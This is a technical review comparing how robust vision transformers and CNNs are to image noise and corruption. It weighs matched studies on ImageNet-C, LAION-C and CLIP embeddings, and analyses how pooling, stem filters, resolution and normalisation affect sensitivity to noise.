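ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and DeiT-S from 2020, so even a well-matched comparison between them is weak evidence about the best members of each family. Differences within the transformer family can be as large as the gap between the families. *Deeper Insights into the Robustness of ViTs towards Common Corruptions* (2022) compares several transformers on ImageNet-C. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, and the first version of PVT, a transformer that works at several resolutions, did much worse than DeiT. The second version of PVT had a mean corruption error 13.96 points lower than the large model of the first version. That difference is larger than the 12.8 points between ViT-L/16 and BiT in Paul and Chen's study, although the models and training data differ.

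Newer CNNs also do better than ResNet-50. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared transformers with recent CNNs, particularly ConvNeXt, and found no clear winner. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) had earlier compared many architectures and training techniques in the *RobustART* benchmark. They found that, with comparable model sizes and aligned training settings, CNNs were more robust than transformers to natural corruptions but less robust to adversarial ones.

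The natural-corruption ranking in *RobustART* conflicts with the results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. The choice of models may explain part of the conflict, since a family's rank depends on which models represent it. The conflict at least rules out the claim that any transformer will beat any CNN of the same size.

### Corrupting only part of the picture

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) report one of the best-matched comparisons in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* They trained two pairs of networks on ImageNet, using the same recipe for both networks in each pair. The first pair was ResNet-50 (25 million weights, 78.8% clean accuracy) and DeiT-small (22 million, 79.9%). The second was ResNet-18 (12 million, 69.4%) and DeiT-tiny (5 million, 72.2%).

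They then took 10,000 pictures that both networks in a pair had classified correctly and divided each into the 196 patches that a DeiT takes as input. They corrupted a random selection of the patches, using the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 5. Their score, the fooling rate, is the percentage of these pictures that a network gets wrong after the corruption. Both networks start from 100% on the same pictures, so their difference in clean accuracy does not directly affect the score.

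| Corrupted patches | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (16% of the picture) | 3.7% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| 96 (49%) | 18.2% | 7.4% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| 160 (82%) | 43.4% | 22.1% | 56.4% | 35.8% |
| 196 (all) | 49.8% | 38.9% | 61.3% | 55.9% |

The transformers did better in every row, but their advantage was greatest when part of the image remained clean. With 160 corrupted patches, DeiT-small's fooling rate was 21.3 points below ResNet-50's. Corrupting the remaining 36 patches raised DeiT-small's rate by 16.8 points and ResNet-50's by 6.4, which halved the gap. For the smaller pair of models, the gap fell from 20.6 points to 5.4.

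Gu and colleagues attribute the advantage to attention. The attention weights in each layer add up to 1, so giving a corrupted patch less weight leaves more for the clean ones. Their attention maps show DeiT giving less weight to corrupted patches that cover the main object. This would explain why the advantage in the table shrinks when every patch is corrupted, since there are no clean patches left to give more weight to. It does not explain why the transformers still kept some advantage in that case, which is the closest to ordinary camera noise.

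The placement of the corrupted squares may also have favoured the transformers. Each square coincided with one of DeiT's input patches, so every patch was either entirely clean or entirely corrupted. Many of ResNet's filters covered both clean and corrupted pixels, including the artificial edge between them. Gu and colleagues found the same advantage with larger, 32×32-pixel squares, but these were also aligned with the input patches, each covering exactly four. Shifting the squares by half a patch would show whether alignment matters for natural corruptions.

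The supplement to the conference version, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, breaks down the results for 32, 96 and 160 corrupted patches by severity and by type of corruption, including Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Gu and colleagues report that the DeiTs had lower fooling rates than the ResNets on these partly corrupted images at all five severity levels.

The same paper gives a reason to distrust comparisons with BiT. BiT differs from an ordinary ResNet in two training techniques: weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of each filter, and group normalisation, which uses statistics of the current image where batch normalisation uses stored ones. Gu and colleagues added these to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked one patch of each picture:

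| Technique added | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 35.9% |
| Weight standardisation | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Group normalisation | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Both | 93.8% | 71.1% |

Both techniques nearly doubled the fooling rate, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The perturbations were adversarial, so the table doesn't show whether the techniques raise or lower robustness to random noise. Adversarial patches also reversed the order of the two families: a single patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. Still, two CNNs with the same basic architecture and clean accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, and the early studies compared ViTs only with BiT models or with ResNets trained by an older recipe.

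### When the training data already contain noise

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests how well models trained on web pictures handle unfamiliar images, because web training data already contains blur, noise and compression artefacts. They searched the 400-million-picture version of LAION, a family of datasets of captioned web pictures, and easily found examples that resembled each group of ImageNet-C corruptions, including noise.

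The paper that introduced LAION-C also compared the datasets using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a neural network's features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. By this measure, ImageNet-C is more like LAION's web images than LAION-C is, but the distance does not show how many web images have noise as strong as level 5.

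If the argument is right, a web-trained ViT may beat an ImageNet-trained CNN on noisy images because its training data included more of them. Two models trained on the same web data can still be compared fairly, but the comparison measures accuracy on kinds of noise that may have been in that data.

LAION-C replaces the old corruptions with six artificial ones, each at five levels:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar colour.
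- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring cells of a grid much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with up to 1,000 overlapping figures.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other pictures.

None of these is random pixel noise, so LAION-C is useful here mainly for checking whether transformers keep their advantage when familiarity with the corruption is less likely to help. The models choose among 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "boat". The table gives accuracy in percent for selected models and for people. EVA-G is a very large ViT trained partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

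| | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C average | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.6 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 88.6 | 54.8 | 53.0 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 77.4 | 52.2 | 20.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.6 | 42.3 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 43.8 | 54.2 | 50.4 | 23.2 |
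| ViT-B/32 | 85.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 35.8 | 35.2 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |
| Best person | – | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | – | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |

ViT-H/14 is nearly three times as accurate as ResNet-50 on noisy images, but their training data also differed. The ResNet was trained only on ImageNet, while the ViT was first trained on two billion LAION images. ConvNeXt-XXL is a much better match for the ViT because it was also trained on LAION and has the same clean accuracy. It trails the ViT by only 2.5 points, less than the three-point difference that Li and colleagues designed the benchmark to detect. In the next size down, ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B/32 by 5.9 points, although this ViT has unusually large patches and lower clean accuracy.

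Even the ViT's 2.5-point lead is doubtful. It comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers corruptions, and the paper gives conflicting ViT scores for the last two. The main table lists 64.4% for shapes and 24.6% for stickers, but the table of results by level implies averages of about 12% and 45%. On the four corruptions for which the tables agree, ViT-H/14 averages 63.6% and ConvNeXt-XXL 63.9%, so the two models are practically tied. The 35-point gap between ConvNeXt-XXL and ResNet-50, both CNNs, is far larger than any difference between the families in the matched pairs.

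Li and colleagues set the strongest noise levels so that either people or a ViT-B could only guess. Using a ViT as a reference can hide weaknesses that ViTs share.

The human scores come from 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and together made 11,400 choices. The best person did better than every tested model on mosaic pictures and slightly better on glitched ones. The best models were far ahead on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. Li and colleagues suggest that models recognise some heavily covered objects from what remains of the background. If so, a high score on those corruptions may reflect how well a model uses context more than how well it recognises the object itself.

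### Embeddings under mild noise

The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues extends the comparison to vision foundation models, which turn a picture into a general-purpose list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs use the embedding to classify the picture or estimate distances in the scene. The study covers two model families, CLIP and DINO v2. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from 400 million pictures with captions and exists in ViT and ResNet versions. DINO v2, from Meta, learned from 142 million pictures without labels, and the tested versions are ViTs.

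Liu and colleagues measure how far an embedding moves when the picture changes. Let f(x) be the embedding of picture x, scaled to length 1, and let P(x, k) be the picture after a perturbation of strength k. Their measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings for all the tested strengths, including zero:

DivergenceRadius = min over c of max over k of ‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖,

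where c is the centre of the ball. It is 0 if the perturbation never changes the embedding and 1 if the embeddings spread out so evenly that they cancel. If there are only two embeddings, at an angle θ to each other, the radius is sin(θ/2), so a value of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. In the experiments, five evenly spaced strengths stand for the whole range.

In the study's two comparisons of CLIP models, ViT-B/16 had a lower DivergenceRadius than ResNet-50, and ViT-L/14 had a lower one than RN50×64, a greatly enlarged ResNet. This held for all nine perturbations, including Gaussian noise, and for all three datasets. All four models come from CLIP, so the amount of web data can't explain the difference.

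Model size doesn't easily explain the transformers' advantage either. CLIP's ViT-B/16 has more weights than its ResNet-50 (86 million against 38 million), but ViT-L/14 has fewer than RN50×64 (304 million against 420 million) and still did better. The larger CLIP models also generally had a higher DivergenceRadius than the smaller ones, so the extra weights of ViT-B/16 would be expected to hurt its score.

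The Gaussian noise in this study has σ between 0.02 and 0.10, so most of it is milder than level 1 of ImageNet-C (σ = 0.08). The study therefore covers the everyday noise that ImageNet-C leaves out, but not strong noise.

A small DivergenceRadius does not guarantee good accuracy, because one model's embeddings may all lie closer together than another's. They would then move less under noise, but a smaller movement would also be enough to confuse two classes. A fair comparison between a ViT and a ResNet would divide the movement by the typical distance between classes, or measure accuracy directly.

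Liu and colleagues measured classification accuracy under perturbation for only two models, both ViTs. Averaged over the tested strengths, Gaussian noise lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 66.0% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and from 86.6% to 85.7% for the largest DINO v2 model. On Food101, a set of food photographs, CLIP lost 5.4 points and DINO v2 lost 4.4. For each model, perturbations with a higher DivergenceRadius also caused larger losses, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 across the nine perturbations. The measure is therefore a good guide to which perturbations will reduce a particular model's accuracy most, but these results do not show that the CLIP ResNets lose more accuracy than the CLIP ViTs.

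Within the ViT family, robustness varies with the training method. CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINO v2 ViT-L/14 have the same architecture and size, but DINO v2 had the lower DivergenceRadius for Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and four other perturbations, while CLIP had the lower one for the remaining three. For JPEG compression on ImageNet, the values were 0.038 for DINO v2 and 0.084 for CLIP. For defocus blur, they were 0.146 for DINO v2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Larger models were generally less robust in the CLIP family but more robust in the DINO v2 family.

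### Which differences survive matching

The table sets out the closest comparisons by what they hold equal. A positive lead means that the transformer did better.

| CNN and transformer | Held equal | Still different | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x3 and ViT-B/16, Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ImageNet-21k pretraining, clean accuracy | recipe, normalisation, size | 6.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C |
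| ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, Bai and colleagues | data, epochs, approximate size, clean accuracy | optimiser, augmentation | 9.9 points on ImageNet-C |
| ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, Gu and colleagues | data, recipe, approximate size | clean accuracy, by 1.1 points | 10.9 points of fooling rate at level 5 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL and ViT-H/14, Li and colleagues | LAION pretraining, clean accuracy | later fine-tuning, size | 2.5 points on LAION-C, or −0.3 on the four consistent corruptions |
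| RN50×64 and ViT-L/14, Liu and colleagues | CLIP pretraining | size | lower DivergenceRadius, accuracy not compared |

The best-established difference is the advantage of a DeiT over a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. It persists when the models have equal data, nearly equal size and the same training recipe, and at 10.9 points it is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. The random seed is also an unlikely explanation, since the standard deviation between ResNet-50 seeds was only 2.4 points even on strongly pixelated images.

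The large gains of ViTs with more pretraining come from the combination of architecture and data. A ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet was less accurate on corrupted images than its ResNet counterpart, but the same design was clearly better after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Anyone who downloads a pretrained model gets the benefit whatever its cause, but should not expect it when training a large ViT on a small dataset.

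The broader claim that transformers as a family are more robust than CNNs does not hold. ConvNeXt closes most or all of the gap in the matched comparisons, and some transformers, such as the first PVT, do much worse than DeiT on ImageNet-C. Comparing whole models can't show which parts of ConvNeXt and DeiT are responsible for their robustness.

Transformers fairly clearly handle random noise better than ResNets, but how much better is unclear. ViTs did better than BiT at the strongest noise level in Paul and Chen's study, and DeiTs did better than ResNets on partly noisy images at all five levels. ViT-B/16 also did better than ResNet-50 under five noise distributions in Athreya and Rosen's comparison, though the two models had unequal training. There is much less evidence comparing transformers with ConvNeXt. When Shen and colleagues tested very strong Gaussian noise, the three best networks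 were two ViTs and a ConvNeXt, which suggests that a modern CNN can at least keep up with transformers.

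## Which parts of an architecture make it more or less sensitive to noisy images?

Among architectural choices, pooling has the best-supported effect on noise sensitivity. CNNs that use average pooling instead of max pooling near the input are more accurate on noisy images and about equally accurate on clean ones. Lower input resolution also seems to help, though the reason is less certain. The evidence that larger stem filters and attention help is weaker.

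Much of this evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained ResNets that differ in one component at a time and derived how much noise each component should let through. In the abstract published at ICML 2026, they present these derivations as "causal mechanisms". The derivations hold for idealised components but do not always predict which network is more accurate.

The ResNet experiments used Gaussian noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22, half the strength of the noise in the ImageNet test of 1,174 pretrained models. The five datasets have 7,000 to 16,000 pictures each and cover pets, birds, cars, aircraft and the mixed objects of Caltech-101. Kim and colleagues trained every ResNet from scratch with five random seeds and added noise only at test time. They do not state whether they added it before or after resizing the pictures, which matters for the result on resolution.

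### The size of the stem filter

The output of a stem filter is a weighted sum of pixel values. If the pixels have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the output has a noise variance of σ²‖K‖², where ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Kim and colleagues call ‖K‖² the noise gain. A filter that averages a k×k window has k² weights of 1/k², so its gain is 1/k². Doubling the window's width cuts the gain to a quarter, for example from 0.0039 at 16 pixels to 0.00098 at 32 pixels.

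Their first theorem extends this to any low-pass filter, meaning one that keeps gradual changes in brightness and weakens rapid ones. Let K̂(ω) be the factor by which the filter multiplies a wave of frequency ω. The theorem assumes that

|K̂(ω)| ≤ (1 + βk‖ω‖)^(−1−δ)

for some positive constants β and δ, so a wider filter starts to weaken waves at a lower frequency. By Parseval's identity, ‖K‖² equals the average of |K̂(ω)|² over all frequencies. The number of frequencies at a distance r from zero grows in proportion to r, so this average is at most a constant times

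∫ r(1 + βkr)^(−2−2δ) dr.

Substituting u = 1 + βkr brings a factor of 1/(β²k²) outside the integral. The remaining integral is bounded by a finite constant that does not depend on k, so ‖K‖² ≤ C/k².

In simulations of averaging filters between 4 and 32 pixels wide, Kim and colleagues found that the gain matched 1/k² to within about half a percent. They also checked the low-pass assumption, but only on averaging and Gaussian-blur filters, which are low-pass by design. Trained stems may not be low-pass, since they can include filters such as edge detectors, whose positive and negative weights roughly cancel, so that they remove gradual changes and keep sharp ones. Computing K̂ for the stems of the public models would show how many meet the assumption.

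A low-pass filter also removes part of the picture. Averaging over 32 pixels turns fine black and white stripes into plain grey, which suppresses the noise but destroys the pattern as well. What matters is how large the filter's response to a pattern is compared with the noise. For a pattern s, the ratio of the two energies is

(K₁s₁ + K₂s₂ + …)² / (σ²‖K‖²).

Halving every weight leaves this ratio unchanged, so a small noise gain is not an advantage in itself. The ratio is largest, at ‖s‖²/σ², when the filter has the same shape as the pattern. If the pattern fills the window, doubling the window's width quadruples this maximum. A large filter can therefore gain as much as the theorem suggests without being low-pass. But a network with small filters can make the same gain in a later layer by adding the responses from four neighbouring windows.

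In a ViT, the number of filters matters too. The patch embedding of a base-size ViT turns the 768 numbers in a 16-pixel patch into 768 features, so it can pass on the whole patch, including the noise. A 32-pixel patch contains 3,072 numbers, but the embedding still has only 768 features, so it has to discard at least three quarters of the dimensions. If it keeps the smooth part of the patch, it loses most of the noise and some fine detail. This may be why larger patches looked so good by rank difference in the ImageNet results, even though they never gave higher accuracy under noise in the seven matched pairs.

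In the ResNet-50 experiments, accuracy under noise rose with the size of the stem filter, and Kim and colleagues report that the error tended to fall quadratically with filter size. That pattern does not follow from the theorem, because error is not proportional to noise energy. By the formula for a flat decision boundary, halving the standard deviation of the noise can cut the failure rate from 16% to 2.3% for an image fairly far from the boundary, but only from 40% to 31% for one close to it.

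### Input resolution

The second theorem covers anti-aliased downsampling, which blurs an image slightly before shrinking it. When the image shrinks by a factor s, each new pixel averages about s² old ones, so the noise energy per pixel falls to about 1/s² of its original value. Shrinking from 384 to 224 pixels per side gives s = 1.71 and leaves about 34% of the noise energy.

This applies only if the noise is in the image before it is shrunk, as with camera noise. If the experimenter adds noise after resizing, every pixel has the same σ at both resolutions. The larger image then has 2.9 times as many noisy samples of the same scene, which should favour the higher resolution. In all twelve matched pairs of ViTs from the ImageNet test, the lower-resolution model lost less accuracy. This fits the theorem if Kim and colleagues added the noise before resizing, but it would need another explanation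 if they added it afterwards.

Even when the noise comes first, shrinking the picture doesn't give the network any new information. Suppose a feature depends on the average brightness of a region of n pixels at the higher resolution. If each pixel has noise variance σ², the average has noise variance σ²/n. After the picture is shrunk by a factor of s on each side, the region has n/s² pixels, each with noise variance σ²/s², so the variance of the average is still σ²/n. A network that used only coarse shapes would therefore do equally well at both resolutions. A high-resolution network presumably loses more because it also relies on fine detail, where noise does the most damage. One way to test this would be to shrink noisy pictures to 224 pixels, enlarge them again and give them to the 384-pixel network. If its accuracy improved, the fine-scale noise would be responsible for the extra loss.

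### Pooling

The theory is simplest for a window of m values that are equal in the clean picture and have independent Gaussian noise. Average pooling has no bias, and its error has variance σ²/m. Max pooling has a positive bias, because the largest noisy value is at least as high as the noisy version of the largest clean value, whose expected error is zero. Nearest-neighbour pooling keeps one value from a fixed position and discards the rest, so its error has variance σ². For a 3×3 window, the exact figures are:

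| Pooling | Bias | Variance of the error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.11σ² | 0.11σ² |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0 | σ² | σ² |
| Max | 1.49σ | 0.36σ² | 2.56σ² |

Kim and colleagues tested all three by changing only the pooling step in the stem of a ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage test accuracy under noise, with the standard deviation over five seeds in brackets.

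| Dataset | Max | Nearest-neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 (0.9) | 42.3 (3.2) | 49.3 (1.8) |
| Caltech-101 | 57.2 (1.3) | 56.7 (1.1) | 60.8 (1.9) |
| Aircraft | 27.3 (3.6) | 24.7 (1.8) | 43.1 (3.1) |
| Birds | 26.1 (1.7) | 25.6 (2.6) | 26.8 (1.2) |
| Cars | 42.2 (2.8) | 46.9 (1.3) | 51.2 (2.1) |

Average pooling did best on every dataset, although the difference on birds is small enough to be chance. The test was repeated with two other ResNets, of 50 and 101 layers. Average pooling beat max pooling in all 15 combinations of network and dataset, by 0.4 to 15.8 points and by 5.6 on average. It sacrificed little accuracy on clean pictures. In the other 50-layer network, for instance, the two kinds of pooling were within 1.6 points of each other. Because these networks share the same data and training recipe, comparing them gives much stronger evidence about a component's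 effect than comparing downloaded models.

The results fit the theorem less well for max and nearest-neighbour pooling. Max pooling has the larger mean squared error in the table of exact figures, but it gave higher accuracy than nearest-neighbour pooling in 11 of the 15 combinations. This is probably because most of its error is bias. Where the clean values are equal, the bias raises them all by the same amount, and later layers may tolerate a uniform shift better than random variation. If the methods are ranked by the variance of their error, max pooling should come second to average pooling, as it did in most of the tests.

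The reduction in noise from average pooling is also smaller in a real ResNet than in the theorem. The stem's 7×7 filters move two pixels at a time, so neighbouring outputs share most of their input pixels and much of their noise. If the filters were plain averages, pooling nine outputs would leave 56% of the noise variance, compared with 11% if the noise in each output were independent. Averaging can weaken the signal too. If only one of nine values responds to a feature, averaging reduces that response to a ninth but the standard deviation of independent noise only to a third, whereas max pooling would keep the response at full strength. Averaging therefore suits features that spread across several neighbouring positions, and the experiments suggest that enough of a ResNet's early features do so for averaging to help.

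Another set of ResNet-50 variants changes how the later stages shrink their feature maps. Variant D averages neighbouring values, while variants C and S read only one value in four. All three have a stem of three small convolutions, but the stem in S has twice as many feature maps as the stems in C and D. Test accuracy under noise, in percent, was:

| Dataset | D (averaging, narrow stem) | C (no averaging, narrow stem) | S (no averaging, wide stem) |
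|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 36.1 | 34.0 | 22.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 49.5 |
| Aircraft | 30.4 | 26.1 | 5.5 |
| Birds | 27.7 | 25.2 | 13.7 |
| Cars | 53.2 | 40.5 | 28.5 |

The wider stem has a larger effect than pooling on four of the five datasets, although Kim and colleagues describe pooling as the core difference between the variants. S, which has the wider stem, is 8.3 to 20.6 points less accurate than C, and none of the theorems explains why more feature maps should make a network more sensitive to noise. Kim and colleagues list only noisy accuracy for C and S, so some of this gap may already exist on clean images. Pooling does help, as D is more accurate than C on all five datasets, and clearly so on aircraft, birds and cars. The two-point difference on pets means little, because accuracy varied by about 10 points between seeds for both variants.

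Once the stem used average pooling, using it throughout the network added little. For the original ResNet-50, accuracy under noise rose or fell by less than one point on every dataset. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing noise early.

Average pooling is less suitable for impulse noise. If each pixel has a probability q of turning black or white, with equal chance of each, the expected average over a flat area of brightness x shifts by q(½ − x), so it is unbiased only for mid-grey. Kim and colleagues point out that median pooling, which takes the middle value in the window, recovers the clean brightness of a flat area if fewer than half the pixels in the window are affected, but they did not train networks with it.

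### Input normalisation

Before an image enters the network, preprocessing subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by a second constant, c. Many supervised ViTs use c = 0.5 for every channel, while CLIP uses values from 0.261 to 0.276. Dividing by c turns noise of standard deviation σ into noise of standard deviation σ/c. If the network can magnify a change in its input by at most a factor L, then preprocessing and network together can magnify a change in the pixels by at most L/c, where c is the smallest of the three channel constants. For the same L, this bound is about 1.9 times as high for CLIP as for a ViT that uses c = 0.5.

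The weak point is the assumption of equal L. Dividing by a smaller constant magnifies the image and the noise equally, so their ratio doesn't change, and a network could cancel the effect completely with stem weights 1.91 times smaller. The bound also describes the most damaging possible perturbation, which random noise almost never resembles. Kim and colleagues confirmed the factor on random linear maps, which checks the algebra but not the behaviour of a trained ViT.

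Changing the constants still had a large effect in practice. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned six CLIP ViTs on each of the five datasets, once with CLIP's constants and once with 0.5. Accuracy under noise was higher with 0.5 in all 30 cases, by 3.5 to 21.6 points. On the pets dataset, they also tried the standard ImageNet constants, which are smaller than CLIP's, and all six models did worse than with CLIP's. Someone who fine-tunes a CLIP model for noisy images has good reason to try 0.5.

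The bound does not explain these gains well. For two supervised ViTs put through the same procedure, switching from 0.5 to CLIP's constants raised the bound by the same factor of 1.91 but lowered noisy accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. Something about CLIP's pretrained weights must make the choice of constants matter more. Part of the gain also comes from better fine-tuning overall. On aircraft, OpenAI's original CLIP model gained 16.9 points on noisy pictures with the new constants, but also 11.5 points on clean ones. Training ViTs from scratch with each set of constants would show whether normalisation matters apart from the pretrained weights.

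Kim and colleagues tried to rule out the weights as the cause by replacing individual blocks of a CLIP ViT with the corresponding blocks of a supervised one before fine-tuning. The best whole-block replacement raised accuracy on noisy pet images from 58.4% to 60.8%, far less than changing the constants did. This is only weak evidence that the weights aren't the cause, because blocks from separately trained networks aren't interchangeable, and replacing the second block cut accuracy even on clean images to 40.7%.

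The extra layer normalisation that CLIP ViTs have before the first transformer block helps ViTs handle noise. Kim and colleagues trained ViTs on ImageNet with and without this layer and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring predictions. The layer raised accuracy from 69.0% to 76.1% on noisy images, but by only 0.3 points on clean ones.

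How vulnerable CLIP models seem depends on what they are compared with. On noisy ImageNet pictures, four CLIP versions of the same base-size ViT scored 67.1% to 71.2% accuracy, and four supervised versions scored 60.9% to 74.5%. The CLIP models look weak mainly because their 85% to 86% accuracy on clean pictures would lead one to expect better results on noisy ones.

### Noise and spatial frequency

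Low-pass stems, lower resolution and average pooling all remove rapid changes in brightness, which should make a model less sensitive to noise. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, compared the energy of images and perturbations at each spatial frequency. A photograph has most of its energy at low frequencies, in large areas of similar brightness, while independent pixel noise has the same energy at every frequency. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore higher for broad shapes than for fine texture, so a classifier that depends on fine texture should fail sooner.

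An earlier study, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), measured this sensitivity at every frequency by adding a single wave of fixed strength to the test images and recording the error. Training with Gaussian noise made networks less sensitive to high-frequency corruptions but more sensitive to low-frequency ones such as fog. Making a network ignore fine detail can therefore leave it more vulnerable to low-frequency corruptions.

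Luo and colleagues' method, I-ASIDE, measures how much a trained classifier relies on each frequency range. It divides the spectrum into eight bands and creates 256 versions of each picture, one for every combination of bands. The value of a combination, v, is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, minus the same quantity when all the bands are missing. Each band's score is its Shapley value, which is the average increase in v when that band is added, taken over every possible order of adding the bands. For example, if there were only two bands, and v were 3 for the low band alone, 1 for the high band alone and 5 for both, the low band would add 3 if it came first and 4 if it came second. Its score would be 3.5, and the high band's would be 1.5.

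Trained networks relied on some frequency bands more than others, while untrained ones did not. The three transformers in the study (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-T) had similar profiles across these bands, and Luo and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to use more of the robust, low-frequency features than CNNs do. EfficientNet, a CNN whose designers found its structure by automated search, was comparable to the transformers. Three transformers is a small sample, and their similarity appears in a two-dimensional projection that can exaggerate how tightly points cluster.

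A summary score that gives more weight to low frequencies also correlated with robustness to white noise and with published mean corruption errors. But Luo and colleagues chose the weighting that correlated best with robustness, so some of the agreement comes from that choice. The method also tests classifiers on images with whole frequency bands missing, which look unlike anything in their training data.

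Architecture does not fix a network's preference for low frequencies either. Luo and colleagues trained three CNNs on Caltech-101 after assigning random labels to between 20% and 100% of the images. Each network used the frequency spectrum more evenly as the share of random labels rose. Differences in training data and recipe could therefore also explain some of the difference between CNNs and transformers.

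Attention may make a model less sensitive to noise. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) describes attention as a low-pass filter and convolutions as high-pass filters. If the patch vectors carry independent noise of equal variance and the attention weights aⱼ are fixed, averaging multiplies that variance by the sum of aⱼ². This factor is 1/196 when attention is spread evenly over 196 patches and 1 when it rests on a single patch. Attention can therefore remove much of the noise only when it is spread over many patches, and this may also remove differences between patches. In practice, the weights are not fixed because the network computes them from the same noisy vectors.

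Noise also disturbs a wave's phase, which determines where its bright and dark bands fall and hence where the edges in a picture lie. Gihyun Kim and Jong-Seok Lee (2022), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers against Spatial and Spectral Attacks*, altered magnitude and phase separately. They found that transformers tend to rely more than CNNs on phase and on low frequencies, which sometimes makes them more vulnerable. However, their perturbations were adversarial. Random noise shifts a wave's phase by an angle roughly equal to the noise's magnitude divided by the wave's, so it hardly moves the strong low-frequency waves in a photograph. A transformer could therefore be very sensitive to deliberate phase changes and still cope well with random noise.

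### Moving components between the families

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* tested whether borrowing parts of a transformer's design makes CNNs more robust. It made three changes: a stem that cuts the picture into patches, larger filters in the later layers, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. Even without attention, the resulting CNNs were at least as robust as transformers. Since all the models used the same training recipe, this is good evidence that attention isn't necessary for a transformer's level of robustness. The result also agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that larger stem filters help a ResNet. But the study measured robustness on several kinds of altered pictures, most of them not noisy, so the patch stem might matter more or less under noise alone.

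The opposite experiment keeps the transformer and changes its attention. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, trained small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes to copy the attention maps of a pretrained teacher while learning their own features. He then added a penalty that discouraged different patches from attending to the same places. The strongest penalty reduced this overlap by half the difference between the copying students and models fine-tuned from the teacher's weights. Robustness did not change consistently, and the average change over three seeds was less than one percentage point at each of the four penalty strengths.

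This does not rule out an effect of a few points, because with only three seeds, the 95% intervals around those averages extend 2.6 to 7.7 points either way. The experiment also measured robustness as accuracy on sketches, artworks and unusual photographs, not on noisy images. Under the low-pass account, how much noise attention averages away depends on how sharply each patch focuses its attention, and the penalty barely changed that.

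A smaller test by Ponnock on ImageNet-C is more relevant, though it still mixes noise with other corruptions. One student scored 64.5% when training stopped at epoch 145 and 70.7% after the full 300 epochs, although the overlap in its attention had reached its final value by epoch 24. The three fully trained students scored between 70.7% and 71.2%, compared with 72.2% for a ViT trained from scratch without a teacher and 75.5% for a fine-tuned one. The two comparison models were each run with only one seed, so the students' small deficit against training from scratch may be chance. The gain within a single run shows that longer training can improve robustness substantially while the measured structure of attention stays the same.

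## How should noise in the weights be defined and scaled?

The effect of weight noise with a given standard deviation, σ, depends on the size of the weights. Two networks can compute the same function with weights of very different sizes, and the same σ can ruin one and barely affect the other. Experimenters therefore usually express σ as a fraction of the weights' size. They measure that size in different ways, so "5% noise" can be more than thirty times as strong under one definition as under another.

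### One function, many sets of weights

Most CNNs pass the output of each layer through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that, as a result, a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by α and its outgoing weights divided by α without changing the function the network computes. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that the theory also covers networks with pooling and skip connections, so it applies to ResNets.

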